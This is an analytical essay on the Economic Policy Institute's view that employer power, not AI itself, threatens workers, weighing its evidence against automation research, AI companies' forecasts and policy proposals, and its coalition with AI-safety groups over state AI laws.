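# The Economic Policy Institute on AI: worker power against industry and safety narratives

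## Why does EPI say that power, not AI, is the threat to workers?

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies how economic trends and policies affect working people in the United States. Its economists see artificial intelligence as another new technology, unlikely by itself to take Americans' jobs or hold down their pay. They worry instead about employer power, which is an employer's ability to set pay and conditions below what it would have to offer if employers competed fully for workers. Employers with that power can use a new tool against their workers, but the same tool can benefit workers who have bargaining power, meaning the ability to win better pay and conditions through a union, the option of leaving, or low unemployment.

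Jeff Faux, Robert Reich, Lester Thurow and three others founded the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) in 1986, according to On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Economic Policy Institute*. EPI says it aims to improve the lives of low- and moderate-income families through research and policy ideas. It has close ties to organized labor. As of 2022, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, chaired its board, according to InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of EPI. Unions provided 27 percent of EPI's funding for 2010 through 2014 but 12 percent in 2024, when foundations provided 78 percent, according to EPI's *Describing EPI*. Even so, EPI's remedy for AI includes more unions, which its union backers would want with or without AI, so its evidence deserves close scrutiny.

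Josh Bivens, EPI's chief economist, and Ben Zipperer, a senior economist there, state this view most fully in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024). They carried over much of what they say about AI from an older dispute.

### The quarrel over pay after 1979

In notes to a May 2026 webinar, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) said it was "essentially created" to question the conventional wisdom on technology and the economy. It added that the world had since come to share its view "until AI."

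That conventional wisdom arose to explain a change in American pay around 1979. From 1948 to 1979, hourly pay and labor productivity (the output or income produced in an average hour of work) both roughly doubled. According to the Economic Policy Institute, productivity rose about 92 percent from the end of 1979 to the end of 2025, while the hourly pay and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers rose about 34 percent. Pay also became far more unequal.

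Many economists attribute the inequality to skill-biased technological change, the theory that new technology raises demand for educated workers and so widens pay gaps. Its best-known version is a race between technology and education. Computers make graduates more useful to employers, so demand for them grows. The extra pay that a degree brings (the college wage premium) stays flat if the supply of graduates keeps up with that demand and rises if it falls behind. President Clinton's economic advisers adopted roughly this account in 1995, and its natural remedy is more schooling.

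EPI blamed policy instead. Unions shrank as employers fought them and lawmakers allowed it, Congress let the minimum wage erode, and policymakers tolerated high unemployment for long periods.

For most of the 2010s, the argument depended on timing. By then the theory had a second version, job polarization, in which computers replace routine middle-wage work such as bookkeeping and push employment toward the top and bottom of the pay scale. In *Don't Blame the Robots*, published by EPI and the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) pointed out that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking steadily since the 1950s, including in decades when pay rose across the board, which made the trend a poor explanation for a sudden rise in inequality. They found no polarization in the 2000s, when employment grew mainly in low-wage occupations. If these job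 shifts were driving inequality, occupations gaining workers should also have seen their relative pay rise, but they found little or no such connection in any decade.

David Autor, the MIT economist most closely associated with the polarization account, came to agree that job polarization wasn't present in the 2000s, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States* noted. The education version of the account doesn't fit the timing either. Bivens and Lawrence Mishel, EPI's former president, give the figures in the institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* (2021). The college wage premium grew by about 1 log point (roughly 1 percent) a year between 1979 and 2000, but by only 0.13 log points a year between 2000 and 2019. Yet the gap between high earners (the 95th percentile) and the median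 grew faster in the second period, at 1.00 log points a year against 0.76 in the first. The college premium had nearly stopped growing by then, so it cannot have driven the faster growth in the gap.

These are good arguments against two particular theories, but they do not show that technology had no part in rising inequality. The 2013 paper acknowledged that technological forces "may be behind observed changes in the wage distribution," but said that then-current models did not capture them. EPI's later statements are less guarded. In 2024, Bivens and Zipperer wrote that labor market dysfunction has "very little to do with technological changes," past or future.

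### Two models of the labor market

Bivens and Zipperer think the whole dispute hangs on a choice that economists often make without announcing it, the choice of a model.

In the competitive model, employers and workers are equally powerless. Supply and demand set one wage and one level of employment, and neither side can move far from that point without ending up worse off. So if graduates' pay pulls away from everyone else's, the supply of graduates or the demand for them must have shifted. Researchers can easily count the supply, but they usually have to infer the demand. Suppose graduates become more plentiful and their pay advantage grows anyway. The extra supply should have lowered that advantage, so demand must have risen by even more. An economist who sees computers spreading through offices at the same time is likely to attribute the rise to them. The estimated effect of technology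 is then whatever makes the competitive model fit the pay data. Bivens and Zipperer say direct evidence of the demand shift is "extremely thin."

The other model gives employers power over wages. One form of this power is monopsony, which literally means a single employer. Bivens and Zipperer draw on the economist Alan Manning, who showed that employers can have this power even when workers have other places to work. Changing jobs takes a search and can mean a new commute, different child care and another health plan. Together, these difficulties let an employer pay somewhat less than a fully competitive market would require and still keep most of its staff. The same level of employment is then possible at a range of wages, and where pay falls within that range depends on unions, minimum wage law and how easily people can find other work. Losing a union can therefore lower pay even if the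 supply of workers and the demand for them stay the same.

Minimum wage research supports the second model. Studies often find that a large increase in the minimum wage has no significant effect on employment. A model with only one workable wage has trouble explaining this result, but it makes sense if employers were paying below the competitive level before the increase. Recent experience also fits the second model. Unemployment fell fast, young workers without degrees moved to better-paying jobs, and the pay gap between college and high school graduates narrowed, even though many commentators in 2021 had expected the pandemic to speed up automation and hurt low-paid workers.

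All this makes EPI's explanation possible, but it does not rule out the rival one. Bivens and Zipperer write that in models with employer power, technology is "largely neutral" in how it distributes growth. This claim is stronger than the models require. An employer with power over wages still compares what a worker adds with what the worker costs, so if software makes one group more valuable and another easier to replace, their pay can diverge under monopsony too. Giving up the competitive model removes the presumption that technology caused the divergence, but how much technology and policy each contributed still has to be measured.

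### Watching workers or paying them

Technology also affects pay in a way that mainstream economics has mostly neglected, and EPI's account of this is more original. It starts from a 1985 paper by the economist Samuel Bowles. Employers buy hours but need effort, which they get mainly through the threat of dismissal. They can strengthen that threat by spending money on close monitoring, so that slacking is usually noticed, or on higher wages, so that losing the job hurts more.

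Bivens and Zipperer give no formula, but their reasoning can be written as one. Let w be the hourly wage, v what the worker could earn elsewhere, e the value to the worker of slacking, and p the chance that the employer catches and fires a slacker. The worker gains nothing by slacking if p × (w − v) is at least e, so the lowest wage that secures full effort is v + e/p. With v at $20, e at $1 and p at one in five, the firm has to pay $25. If cheap surveillance software raises p to one in two, the firm has to pay only $22. Effort and output stay the same, but the worker loses $3 an hour and the firm gains that amount minus the cost of the software. Where employer power has already depressed wages elsewhere, v is also lower, so a worker fired from a job at a given wage loses more.

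Bivens and Zipperer add that measured productivity would drop, because more of the firm's paid hours would go to monitoring instead of production. That would be true if people did the monitoring, but software that needs few supervisors would leave output per hour about the same.

In the arithmetic above, the wage fell only because surveillance got cheaper, while everyone's bargaining power stayed the same. But Bivens and Zipperer argue that technology is probably not what mainly decides between the two strategies. They say that if the workers organize a union, the choice is "essentially decided": wages go up, and people work hard because the job is worth keeping.

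EPI's main example is the electronic "black box" in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first installed the boxes to check that drivers were taking the rest that safety rules require. Now a large part of their appeal is that they let companies pay drivers only for the time they spend moving cargo forward. One maker advertised the device to managers as like sitting next to every driver, every second of the drive.

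During the port backlogs of 2021 and 2022, truckers waited hours and sometimes days to pick up a load, often without pay. A device that can detect whether a truck is on the highway can also detect whether it is waiting at the port, so a company could verify the wait, though it might object that it only knows a driver is working once the load is on the truck. The same record that lets a company withhold pay for idle time could also prove that the driver is owed it. Bivens and Zipperer argue that how the record is used depends on whether companies or drivers have more power, and that drivers have lost theirs since the 1970s through deregulation and the decline of their union. They suppose that if the device had appeared in the 1950s, the Teamsters, then the drivers' powerful union, would have kept it out of trucks.

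The example shows that the device alone does not determine the pay rule. The 1950s scenario is a guess, though (EPI writes "one imagines"), and it also suggests that the device matters, since a union would fight to keep it out only if it threatened the union's members. The fairer reading is that technology and weak bargaining power do the damage jointly, and that EPI calls power the root because public policy can change it across the whole economy at once. Calling power the root is reasonable as a guide to action, but it understates the device's role in causing the harm.

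### Technology as an alibi

In the 2024 report, Bivens and Zipperer write that blaming inequality on "bloodless, apolitical forces" such as technology gives a "convenient alibi" to those who backed the policies that produced it. If computers widened the pay gap, nobody chose it and there is no decision to reverse. This argument is at least a decade older than the AI debate. CEPR (2013) called the technology story comforting to elites because it makes inequality "something that happened, not something they did."

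Bivens and Zipperer use hiring software to show how blaming technology can distract from policies that would help workers more. In the mid-2010s, many employers used automated systems that instantly rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months, and some reformers proposed banning the practice. They argue that a ban would not have fixed the underlying problem, which was that aggregate demand (the total spending of households, businesses and governments) was too low to create enough jobs for everyone looking. Without the filter, one unemployed person would have taken a job from another, and employers swamped with applications would have found another shortcut, such as asking for degrees that the work did not need. More spending would have created jobs for both people. Bivens and Zipperer expect policymakers to make the same mistake with AI by rushing to pass narrow rules while neglecting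 the broader remedies of stronger social insurance, easier union organizing and low unemployment.

The charge has two weaknesses. A story can suit powerful people and still be true, so the alibi argument depends entirely on the wage evidence and adds nothing to it. The claim that attention to technology crowds out attention to power is also only asserted, and one of the report's own examples counts against it. Bivens and Zipperer praise the contract in which the Writers Guild of America won limits on the use of AI to undercut writers' credits. In that case, worry about a specific technology gave a union something to bargain over. The 2026 webinar notes do say it would be "great" if alarm about AI built momentum for broader reforms, but they add that most of the policy debate was heading toward AI-specific measures.

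### The case that automation itself moves pay

As part of their evidence, Bivens and Zipperer quote Autor, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, who reported in 2020 that disruptive change from computers, robots and AI "is not to be found" in their estimates of demand for graduates. Bivens and Zipperer leave out the rest of the sentence, which EPI's 2021 paper quotes in full. In it, the three economists warn that their "two-factor setup" may measure the effects of such technologies poorly. The setup sorts everyone into college and noncollege workers, so it would barely register a machine that replaced machinists but not home health aides.

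Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, divided workers into many narrow demographic groups and estimated how much each group had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. The groups that lost the most tasks to machines also fell furthest behind in pay. This displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades. They also tested the causes EPI emphasizes and concluded that rising market power and the decline of unions "do not appear to play a major role in US wage inequality."

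That is nearly the opposite of EPI's position. Bivens and Zipperer do not cite the paper, so readers have to infer any reply from what EPI's economists wrote about other work.

EPI's economists would probably begin with the pace of automation. Business investment in computer hardware grew by nearly 16 percent a year from 1995 to 2002 but by under 5 percent from 2007 to 2016. Software investment followed the same pattern, and productivity growth slowed as well. EPI's economists argue that if machines were remaking the wage structure, the effect would appear in these figures. But Acemoglu and Restrepo find that large changes in inequality can go together with modest productivity gains. A machine that does a task only slightly more cheaply than a person still displaces the person, while adding little to output. Slow productivity growth therefore doesn't rule out automation as a cause of inequality.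 Bivens and Zipperer's own monitoring model weakens their argument in the same way, since in it technology cuts pay while productivity stays flat or falls. The slowdown in investment supports EPI's case better, though total spending on computers is a rough measure of how much of it replaces people.

A second reply concerns method. When the same two economists reported in 2017 that industrial robots had cost jobs and wages, Mishel and Bivens responded in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017). They accepted the comparisons between local areas as "high-quality" but rejected the national totals, which depended on a model that assumed full employment and perfectly competitive labor markets. The economics blog Noahpinion later called that rebuttal convincing. It applies only partly to the 2021 paper. The paper's simulation of economy-wide effects depends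 on a model, but its link between lost tasks and lost pay comes from comparing groups in the data, much like the local comparisons that Mishel and Bivens accepted.

EPI's argument is stronger for the highest earners. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare groups of workers with one another, which does little to explain why pay for executives and financiers grew faster than everyone else's. That gap accounts for a large part of the rise in inequality, and EPI's economists have long cited it as evidence against technological explanations.

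The effects of automation and lost bargaining power may also be harder to separate than either side allows. Mishel and Bivens themselves described a case in which robots displace jobs mainly in heavily unionized industries, and wages fall because workers have lost their union. That loss could correctly be attributed to either automation or reduced bargaining power. The 2021 paper also doesn't establish whether stronger unions would have led employers to choose different machines or won displaced workers a better deal.

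Mishel and Bivens wrote in an endnote that building up bargaining power works only so long as institutions matter for wages and automation "has not made workers obsolete at living wages." They conceded that if technology ever left some workers unemployable at a decent wage, a universal basic income might be the only policy able to support those workers. In 2017 they saw no evidence that this had begun.

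## Why does EPI doubt both mass job loss and promised abundance?

AI companies forecast that AI will take a large share of office jobs, perhaps within a few years, and they promise to share the wealth it creates. EPI's economists doubt both the forecast and the promise. They argue that the government can keep people in work by keeping spending high enough, and that workers will see little of the new wealth unless they have the bargaining power to claim it. EPI's publications on AI rarely name the companies, so this contrast comes mostly from comparing the two sides' documents.

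### Forecasts of lost jobs, promises of shared wealth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, believes AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, according to the columnist Ezra Klein in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*.

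Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, shows that Amodei's emphasis has shifted since then. In May 2026, Amodei suggested that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people expand the remaining 10 percent and become far more productive. A month later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI might still cause lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this could be "an intrinsic property of the technology."

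Anthropic's economists sound calmer. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised American unemployment and that he did not expect it to within a year. In September, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, set out three paths to 2030 without assigning probabilities to them. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and barely changes unemployment. In the extreme one, GDP is 32 percent larger, unemployment is nearly 12 percent and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

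OpenAI made its main promises in a 13-page policy paper in April 2026. Its proposals include taxes on automated labor, a public wealth fund seeded partly by AI companies, and trials of a 32-hour week, according to The Next Web (2026). Workers in the trials would lose no pay, and output would have to stay the same, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

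Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it wants the government to give Americans investment accounts, funded partly with shares in AI companies, and to insure displaced workers against lower wages. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance and support rules that slow firms' displacement of workers. For unemployment above historical peaks, it names a universal basic income and taxes on AI use as candidates but does not yet endorse them. The company has also committed $200 million, which Fortune (2026) says will pay for research on such policies.

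### Why higher productivity need not mean fewer jobs

EPI bases its doubts about mass job loss on aggregate demand, the total spending in the economy. Unemployment rises when that spending falls short of what the economy could produce with nearly everyone at work. Bivens and Zipperer compare this to a hotel with rooms and staff for 50 parties. If only 45 book, the hotel doesn't need the staff who would have served the other five.

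A productivity gain can create the same shortfall. In an economy of 100 workers who each produce one unit of output, a 2.5 percent rise in productivity lets them produce 102.5 units. If customers still buy only 100, employers need 97.6 workers, and two or three people lose their jobs. After five years of such gains with flat demand, employers would need only 88 workers. But if spending also grows by 2.5 percent a year, employers still need all 100 workers, and the economy produces more each year.

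Spending tends to grow with output because someone receives the income from it. If they save that income instead of spending it, the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates, and Congress can spend more or lower taxes. Bivens and Zipperer cite the pandemic recovery as an example. Unemployment was 6.7 percent in December 2020, Congress passed two more relief packages, and by the end of 2021 the rate was below 4 percent.

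They also checked whether fast technological progress had caused earlier recessions. In the five recessions before the pandemic, growth in actual GDP fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while growth in potential output slowed by only 0.4 points. If new machines had been making workers redundant, growth in potential output would have sped up, but instead demand collapsed.

EPI relies on a 2018 paper by David Autor and Anna Salomons for its view of jobs in particular industries. Autor and Salomons found that when productivity in one industry rises by 1 percent, employment there falls by about 0.1 percent. Spending from the new income adds almost 0.1 percent to employment, and cheaper supplies for other industries add nearly 0.2 percent, so the economy as a whole gains jobs. They also found that labor's share of income fell in the industries that automated, and that other industries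 did not make up the loss. Bivens and Zipperer leave out this result, which is much less reassuring about pay than the other findings are about jobs.

In 2024, Bivens and Zipperer considered how much new demand AI would require. They started from the average productivity growth between 2007 and 2019, about 1.5 percent a year, and added about 1 point a year, which they took as the most optimistic projection for AI. The resulting 2.5 percent would match U.S. productivity growth in the decades after World War II, when average unemployment was lower than it has been recently.

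That ceiling now looks low, and Bivens himself used a higher one in later briefing notes, the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* He compared the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast of 0.15 points a year with Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points, and noted that productivity had accelerated by about 1.5 points in the late 1990s, a good period for workers. Growth in Anthropic's extreme path is much faster. GDP rises 32 percent over four years, or roughly 7 percent a year, about three times the American average from 2019 to 2024.

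At that speed, demand is only part of the problem. In the model that Korinek and colleagues built, displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations, and much of the unemployment comes from that search. More spending creates vacancies, but it does not quickly turn a paralegal into an electrician. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its policy framework, where it warns that unemployment alongside strong growth could be "more structural than cyclical." (The demand argument also assumes that extra spending hires people, which would stop being true if AI could do nearly all work.)

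The extreme path does not refute EPI, though, because the model ignores government responses and business cycles, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* notes, and EPI's argument is about both. A bigger worry is whether governments would act. Bivens and Zipperer say policymakers can hold unemployment down "should they choose to do so," yet Bivens blames the long slump of the 2010s on policymakers who chose austerity. EPI has a good case that mass unemployment is avoidable, which is a weaker claim than saying it is unlikely.

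### Young graduates as the test case

If AI were already displacing office workers, young graduates should be among the first to suffer. For EPI's *Class of 2026*, Gould and Fast (2026) looked for this in government survey data. They compared people aged 22 to 27 who have only a four-year degree with young workers without a four-year degree, mostly using 12-month averages up to March 2026.

They then measured each group's AI exposure, a score for how far AI could do or change an occupation's tasks. They used a scale from researchers at the Yale Budget Lab that combines several published measures and sets the average occupation at zero. Young graduates averaged 1.00 and young workers without degrees -0.61. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the previous two to three years.

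Gould and Fast blame a general hiring slump. The share of jobs that employers fill with new hires each month had fallen to levels last seen in 2013 and 2014, and it fell most in leisure and hospitality, which employs relatively few young graduates. Fewer workers were also quitting, which left fewer openings for anyone looking for a first job.

The information sector, which includes software publishing and data processing, does look different, with employment falling by 8.5 percent after 2023. But the sector employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. If they lost jobs there at the same rate as the sector's other workers, the losses would equal about 0.2 percent of all young graduates' jobs. The sector had also grown rapidly before 2023, and even after the decline its employment was only 2 percent below the 2019 level.

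*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports a more worrying result. The study used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. Its first version found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to other workers, even after accounting for shocks to particular firms. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work, and older workers in the same occupations did not suffer them.

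The two studies can both be right. Suppose one young graduate in ten works in a highly exposed occupation and 13 percent of those jobs disappear. Employment among all young graduates would fall by 1.3 percent, or less if some of those affected found other work. A drop that small could easily go undetected in EPI's comparison with young workers without degrees, who had their own problems in the job market. Unemployment could then rise equally in both groups for different reasons. EPI's design is good at detecting large job losses among graduates as a group but poor at detecting losses in a few entry-level occupations.

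The payroll study, by contrast, compares younger and older people in the same line of work, which largely removes the effect of any slump that hits everyone in that occupation. It cannot so easily rule out other reasons to stop hiring juniors, such as a technology industry recovering from overhiring, and a relative decline for one group does not show how many jobs the economy has lost. McCrory's findings at Anthropic fit both studies. He found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks are often automated by Claude, the company's AI model, but he did find weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

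More recent national figures are similar. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.2 percent in June, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Even when unemployment is low, a near absence of hiring is harder on people looking for their first job than on people who already have one.

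Company layoff announcements add little evidence of mass job loss from AI. According to the notes to EPI's May 2026 webinar, there is likely "a bit" of AI-washing, which means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Klein offers a plausible motive, which is that a company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors it is cutting jobs because of AI. Even taken at face value, the announcements cover few people. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy where employers lay off or fire well over a million people a month. But the count leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire, and both the payroll study and McCrory see AI's effect in reduced hiring.

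### The same forecast with the opposite lesson

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) shares EPI's doubts about mass job loss, even though it is a pro-technology think tank. According to ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?*, entry-level white-collar jobs make up less than 15 percent of the American labor force. Eliminating half of them over five years would remove about 2.6 million jobs a year, which ITIF likens to six weeks of ordinary layoffs. That comparison understates the harm, because most people laid off in an ordinary year can look for another job of the same kind, and here the jobs themselves would be gone.

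ITIF's figures put a useful limit on Amodei's 2025 forecast. Half of 15 percent is 7.5 percent of the labor force. If unemployment started at 4 percent, about four in five of the displaced workers would have to be unemployed at once to raise the rate to 10 percent, the bottom of his range. Reaching 20 percent would take heavy losses well beyond entry-level office jobs.

Bivens and Zipperer even use ITIF's own figures, compiled in 2017 by its founder, Robert Atkinson, and John Wu, to measure how much employment shifts between occupations. About 13 percent of employment shifted in the 1940s, compared with a rate of about 6 percent per decade between 2010 and 2015. This is good evidence that computers had not sped up these shifts, but the series ends seven years before ChatGPT's release.

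ITIF and EPI disagree about what to do. ITIF says that automation raises productivity, which lowers prices or raises wages, and that people then spend more, which creates jobs. Its advice is to "embrace" automation. EPI accepts much of this reasoning but doubts that the process happens by itself, because spending can fall short for years and employers with power over wages can keep much of the gain.

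### Who would receive the abundance

EPI expects AI to make the country richer but questions who will benefit. Its main evidence is the gap that has opened since 1979 between productivity and the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers.

That gap looks larger or smaller depending on how economists measure it. Martin Feldstein argued in 2008 that economists should compare productivity with the average compensation of all workers, and adjust pay and output for the same prices. EPI adjusts pay for consumer prices, which have risen faster than the prices of what American businesses produce. Feldstein's method removes most of the gap for the decades before 2000.

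EPI replies that an average that includes executives is a poor guide to a typical worker's pay. In a 2015 paper, Bivens and Lawrence Mishel calculated that rising inequality explained over two-thirds of the gap between productivity and median pay from 1973 to 2014. Differences in price measures explained most of the rest. Feldstein's method tests whether employers as a whole pay for productivity. EPI's method is better for judging a promise of shared wealth because it shows whether ordinary workers have kept up.

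Productivity growth can still raise pay despite the gap. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found in 2018 that when productivity grew one percentage point faster, median pay usually grew 0.7 to 1 point faster. That fits EPI's view that technology helps pay while other forces hold it down. It also suggests that workers would gain something from an AI boom even if their bargaining power stayed weak.

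OpenAI's proposed 32-hour week shows how much employers would have to give up for the companies' promises to come true. To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40, workers must produce 25 percent more per hour. If productivity grew 2.5 percent a year, that would take about nine years, and throughout that time the entire gain would have to go to workers as free time, with none left for profits. Nothing in the record since 1979 suggests that employers would agree to this on their own. OpenAI proposes that governments encourage employers and unions to try it, but few American workers have a union to negotiate the terms.

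Anthropic would spread the wealth mainly through public benefits and share ownership. It agrees with EPI on better unemployment insurance, but its framework includes no proposal to strengthen unions. EPI wants workers to get more of the gain in their paychecks, before it becomes profit that Congress would have to tax and redistribute.

EPI also doubts that the boom is secure. According to its webinar notes, AI-related spending supplied about half of American economic growth in 2025. Bivens reaches that figure in his slides *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy* by adding the effects of stock wealth and investment. Households own about $40 trillion in shares. If share prices fell by a quarter, to a more normal level relative to profits, households would lose $10 trillion. They typically cut spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of lost stock wealth, so consumption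 would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65 percent of GDP. Investment in data centers, software and similar items added another 0.35 points beyond its usual contribution. The two effects total about 1 point, in a year when GDP grew by 2.2 percent.

This is a high estimate, and Bivens says he rounded up "aggressively." The larger number is what a fall in share prices would take away, which is not quite the same as what rising prices added in 2025. He also says that AI-related companies account for only 50 to 60 percent of the rise in share prices since 2022, and that a third or more of the computer equipment may come from abroad. Adjusting for both brings the total to about 0.6 points, or a little over a quarter of the year's growth.

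The warning about fragility is more convincing than the estimate. In the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, Bivens argues that both kinds of spending depend on investors expecting large profits, so a fall in share prices would probably reduce investment too. He sees less danger of a financial crisis like that of 2008, because AI companies had so far paid for most of their investment out of profits. If a recession came, he would favor the usual remedies of lower interest rates and aid to struggling families.

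Bivens adds that AI could greatly raise productivity without making much profit. He thinks that would be excellent for ordinary people in the long run. However, people who received their share of the abundance as an account of AI stock would do poorly.

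## Does EPI share any ground with people who fear AI catastrophe?

EPI and several AI safety groups want Congress to set a national minimum standard for AI that leaves states free to go further, but for different reasons. The safety groups worry about existential risk, meaning that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. EPI appears to have published no position on that risk or on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their deepest disagreement, which is visible only when their documents are compared, concerns some safety writers' argument that workers have power because the economy needs their labor, and that AI could end that need.

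### Attention as a scarce resource

Bivens and Zipperer began their 2024 report by saying that AI's implications for national security and disinformation were outside their expertise. EPI may have been silent on existential risk for the same reason, since labor economists have no special insight into whether engineers can keep control of a powerful AI system. Its silence should not count as a rejection of that concern.

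They did make one argument that applies to safety advocates. They wrote that "faddish debates about AI" distract from unequal power in the labor market, and that the attention of policymakers, researchers and advocates is "a scarce resource." As evidence that alarm tends to be faddish, they listed earlier scares over personal computers in the 1980s, the offshoring of office work in the early 2000s and robots in the 2010s. They found no such scare in the late 1990s, when the internet was changing the economy more than any technology had in decades, but unemployment was low and most workers' pay was rising.

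EPI repeated the point when it released a later report on AI and workers. Its policy director, Celine McNicholas, warned in the announcement, *In the age of AI, new report explains how policymakers can empower*, that "exploitative employers" would benefit if advocates neglected longstanding reforms to focus on AI.

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) made a similar complaint directly against the safety movement. Sinha wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the AI debate that September, as they had about once a year since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. EPI's complaint also covers AI-specific rules meant to help workers.

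The argument is a reasonable way to rank policies that might raise wages. Bivens and Zipperer observe that a complete ban on AI progress would do nothing to improve workers' situation. But someone who wants a pause to prevent a catastrophe could agree, because the pause isn't meant to raise pay. To rank preventing a catastrophe below labor law, EPI would need to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, and it has not done so.

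### The letter of April 2026

Forty organizations sent Congress a letter on April 28, 2026, asking it to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. EPI led the effort with We Build Progress, Workshop and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, according to EPI's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

The signers asked Congress for national baseline protections because not every state is acting. They praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor market data, and urged a new House Democratic commission on AI to listen to members who know labor issues. They wrote that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling," so that states could respond as AI changed. They condemned President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and complained that the AI industry, venture capitalists and lobbyists had spent hundreds of millions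 of dollars in a year pressing Congress to stop states from legislating.

To show public support, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) cited polls about safety and regulation. In a Gallup survey on safety and data security, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping existing rules for AI security. That result reflects worries about stolen data as well as dangerous machines. In another poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted new regulations to protect society. Neither result shows support for stronger unions.

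The letter also departs from EPI's usual account of what harms workers. The signers wrote that AI is amplifying old risks to workers and that imbalances of power make the harm worse, while Bivens and Zipperer call the imbalance the root of the problem. The signers also did not ask for easier union organizing, better unemployment insurance or full employment, EPI's main remedies.

The list of signers has since grown to 42. Unions and worker groups form the largest bloc, including the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America West. Another bloc works on civil rights or AI ethics, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Data & Society, the Center for Democracy & Technology and TechTonic Justice. Only three signers focus mainly on AI safety: Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. The Future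 of Life Institute and Oxfam America joined on May 7, after the letter had gone to Congress.

The signers did not explain their motives, but their other work suggests what each group gains. Unions protect the state laws they have won and their chance to win more. The day after the letter, Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told a panel that limiting state authority would leave workers exposed to harm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026).

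Civil rights and ethics groups gain allies against discrimination and surveillance. Data & Society (2026) is especially close to EPI in attributing the rush to adopt AI to "deliberate economic decisions" and in criticizing calls in policy debates for reskilling without addressing existing inequality.

Safety groups protect state laws on the most powerful models. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Safety groups also gain the support of unions with millions of members.

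Signing the letter does not commit the Future of Life Institute to the view that employer power is the main problem with AI, or the unions to supporting a pause. The letter includes no request to test advanced models or limit their development.

EPI's own economists sounded much calmer than the letter, whose signers had written that AI adoption was moving at "breakneck speed" and that workers "cannot afford to wait." Nine days later, EPI held its webinar on AI. Its alarm level was "pretty low – until proven otherwise," according to the EPI notes.

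The letter and the webinar differ partly because the webinar question was about jobs and the economy, while the letter also covered privacy and discrimination. The letter was also urgent because Congress could override state laws at any time, which the webinar notes call "the biggest concern" for state policy. But the signers' claim that AI was amplifying risks to workers is hard to reconcile with the comment in the notes that there is "not a lot of reason" why AI would make weak American labor policies worse. Coalition letters are compromises, so the webinar is probably the better guide to what EPI's economists think.

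One idea in EPI's notes, a "token tax" to reduce AI use, might appeal to people who want to slow AI down. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for their services. EPI gave no rate, and a tax on use would not necessarily make the models safer.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption here means federal action that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The White House had been seeking it for months before the letter. In November 2025, Representative Doris Matsui (2025) objected to a draft of Trump's executive order, warning that federal agencies would identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold broadband grants and other money from states that kept them.

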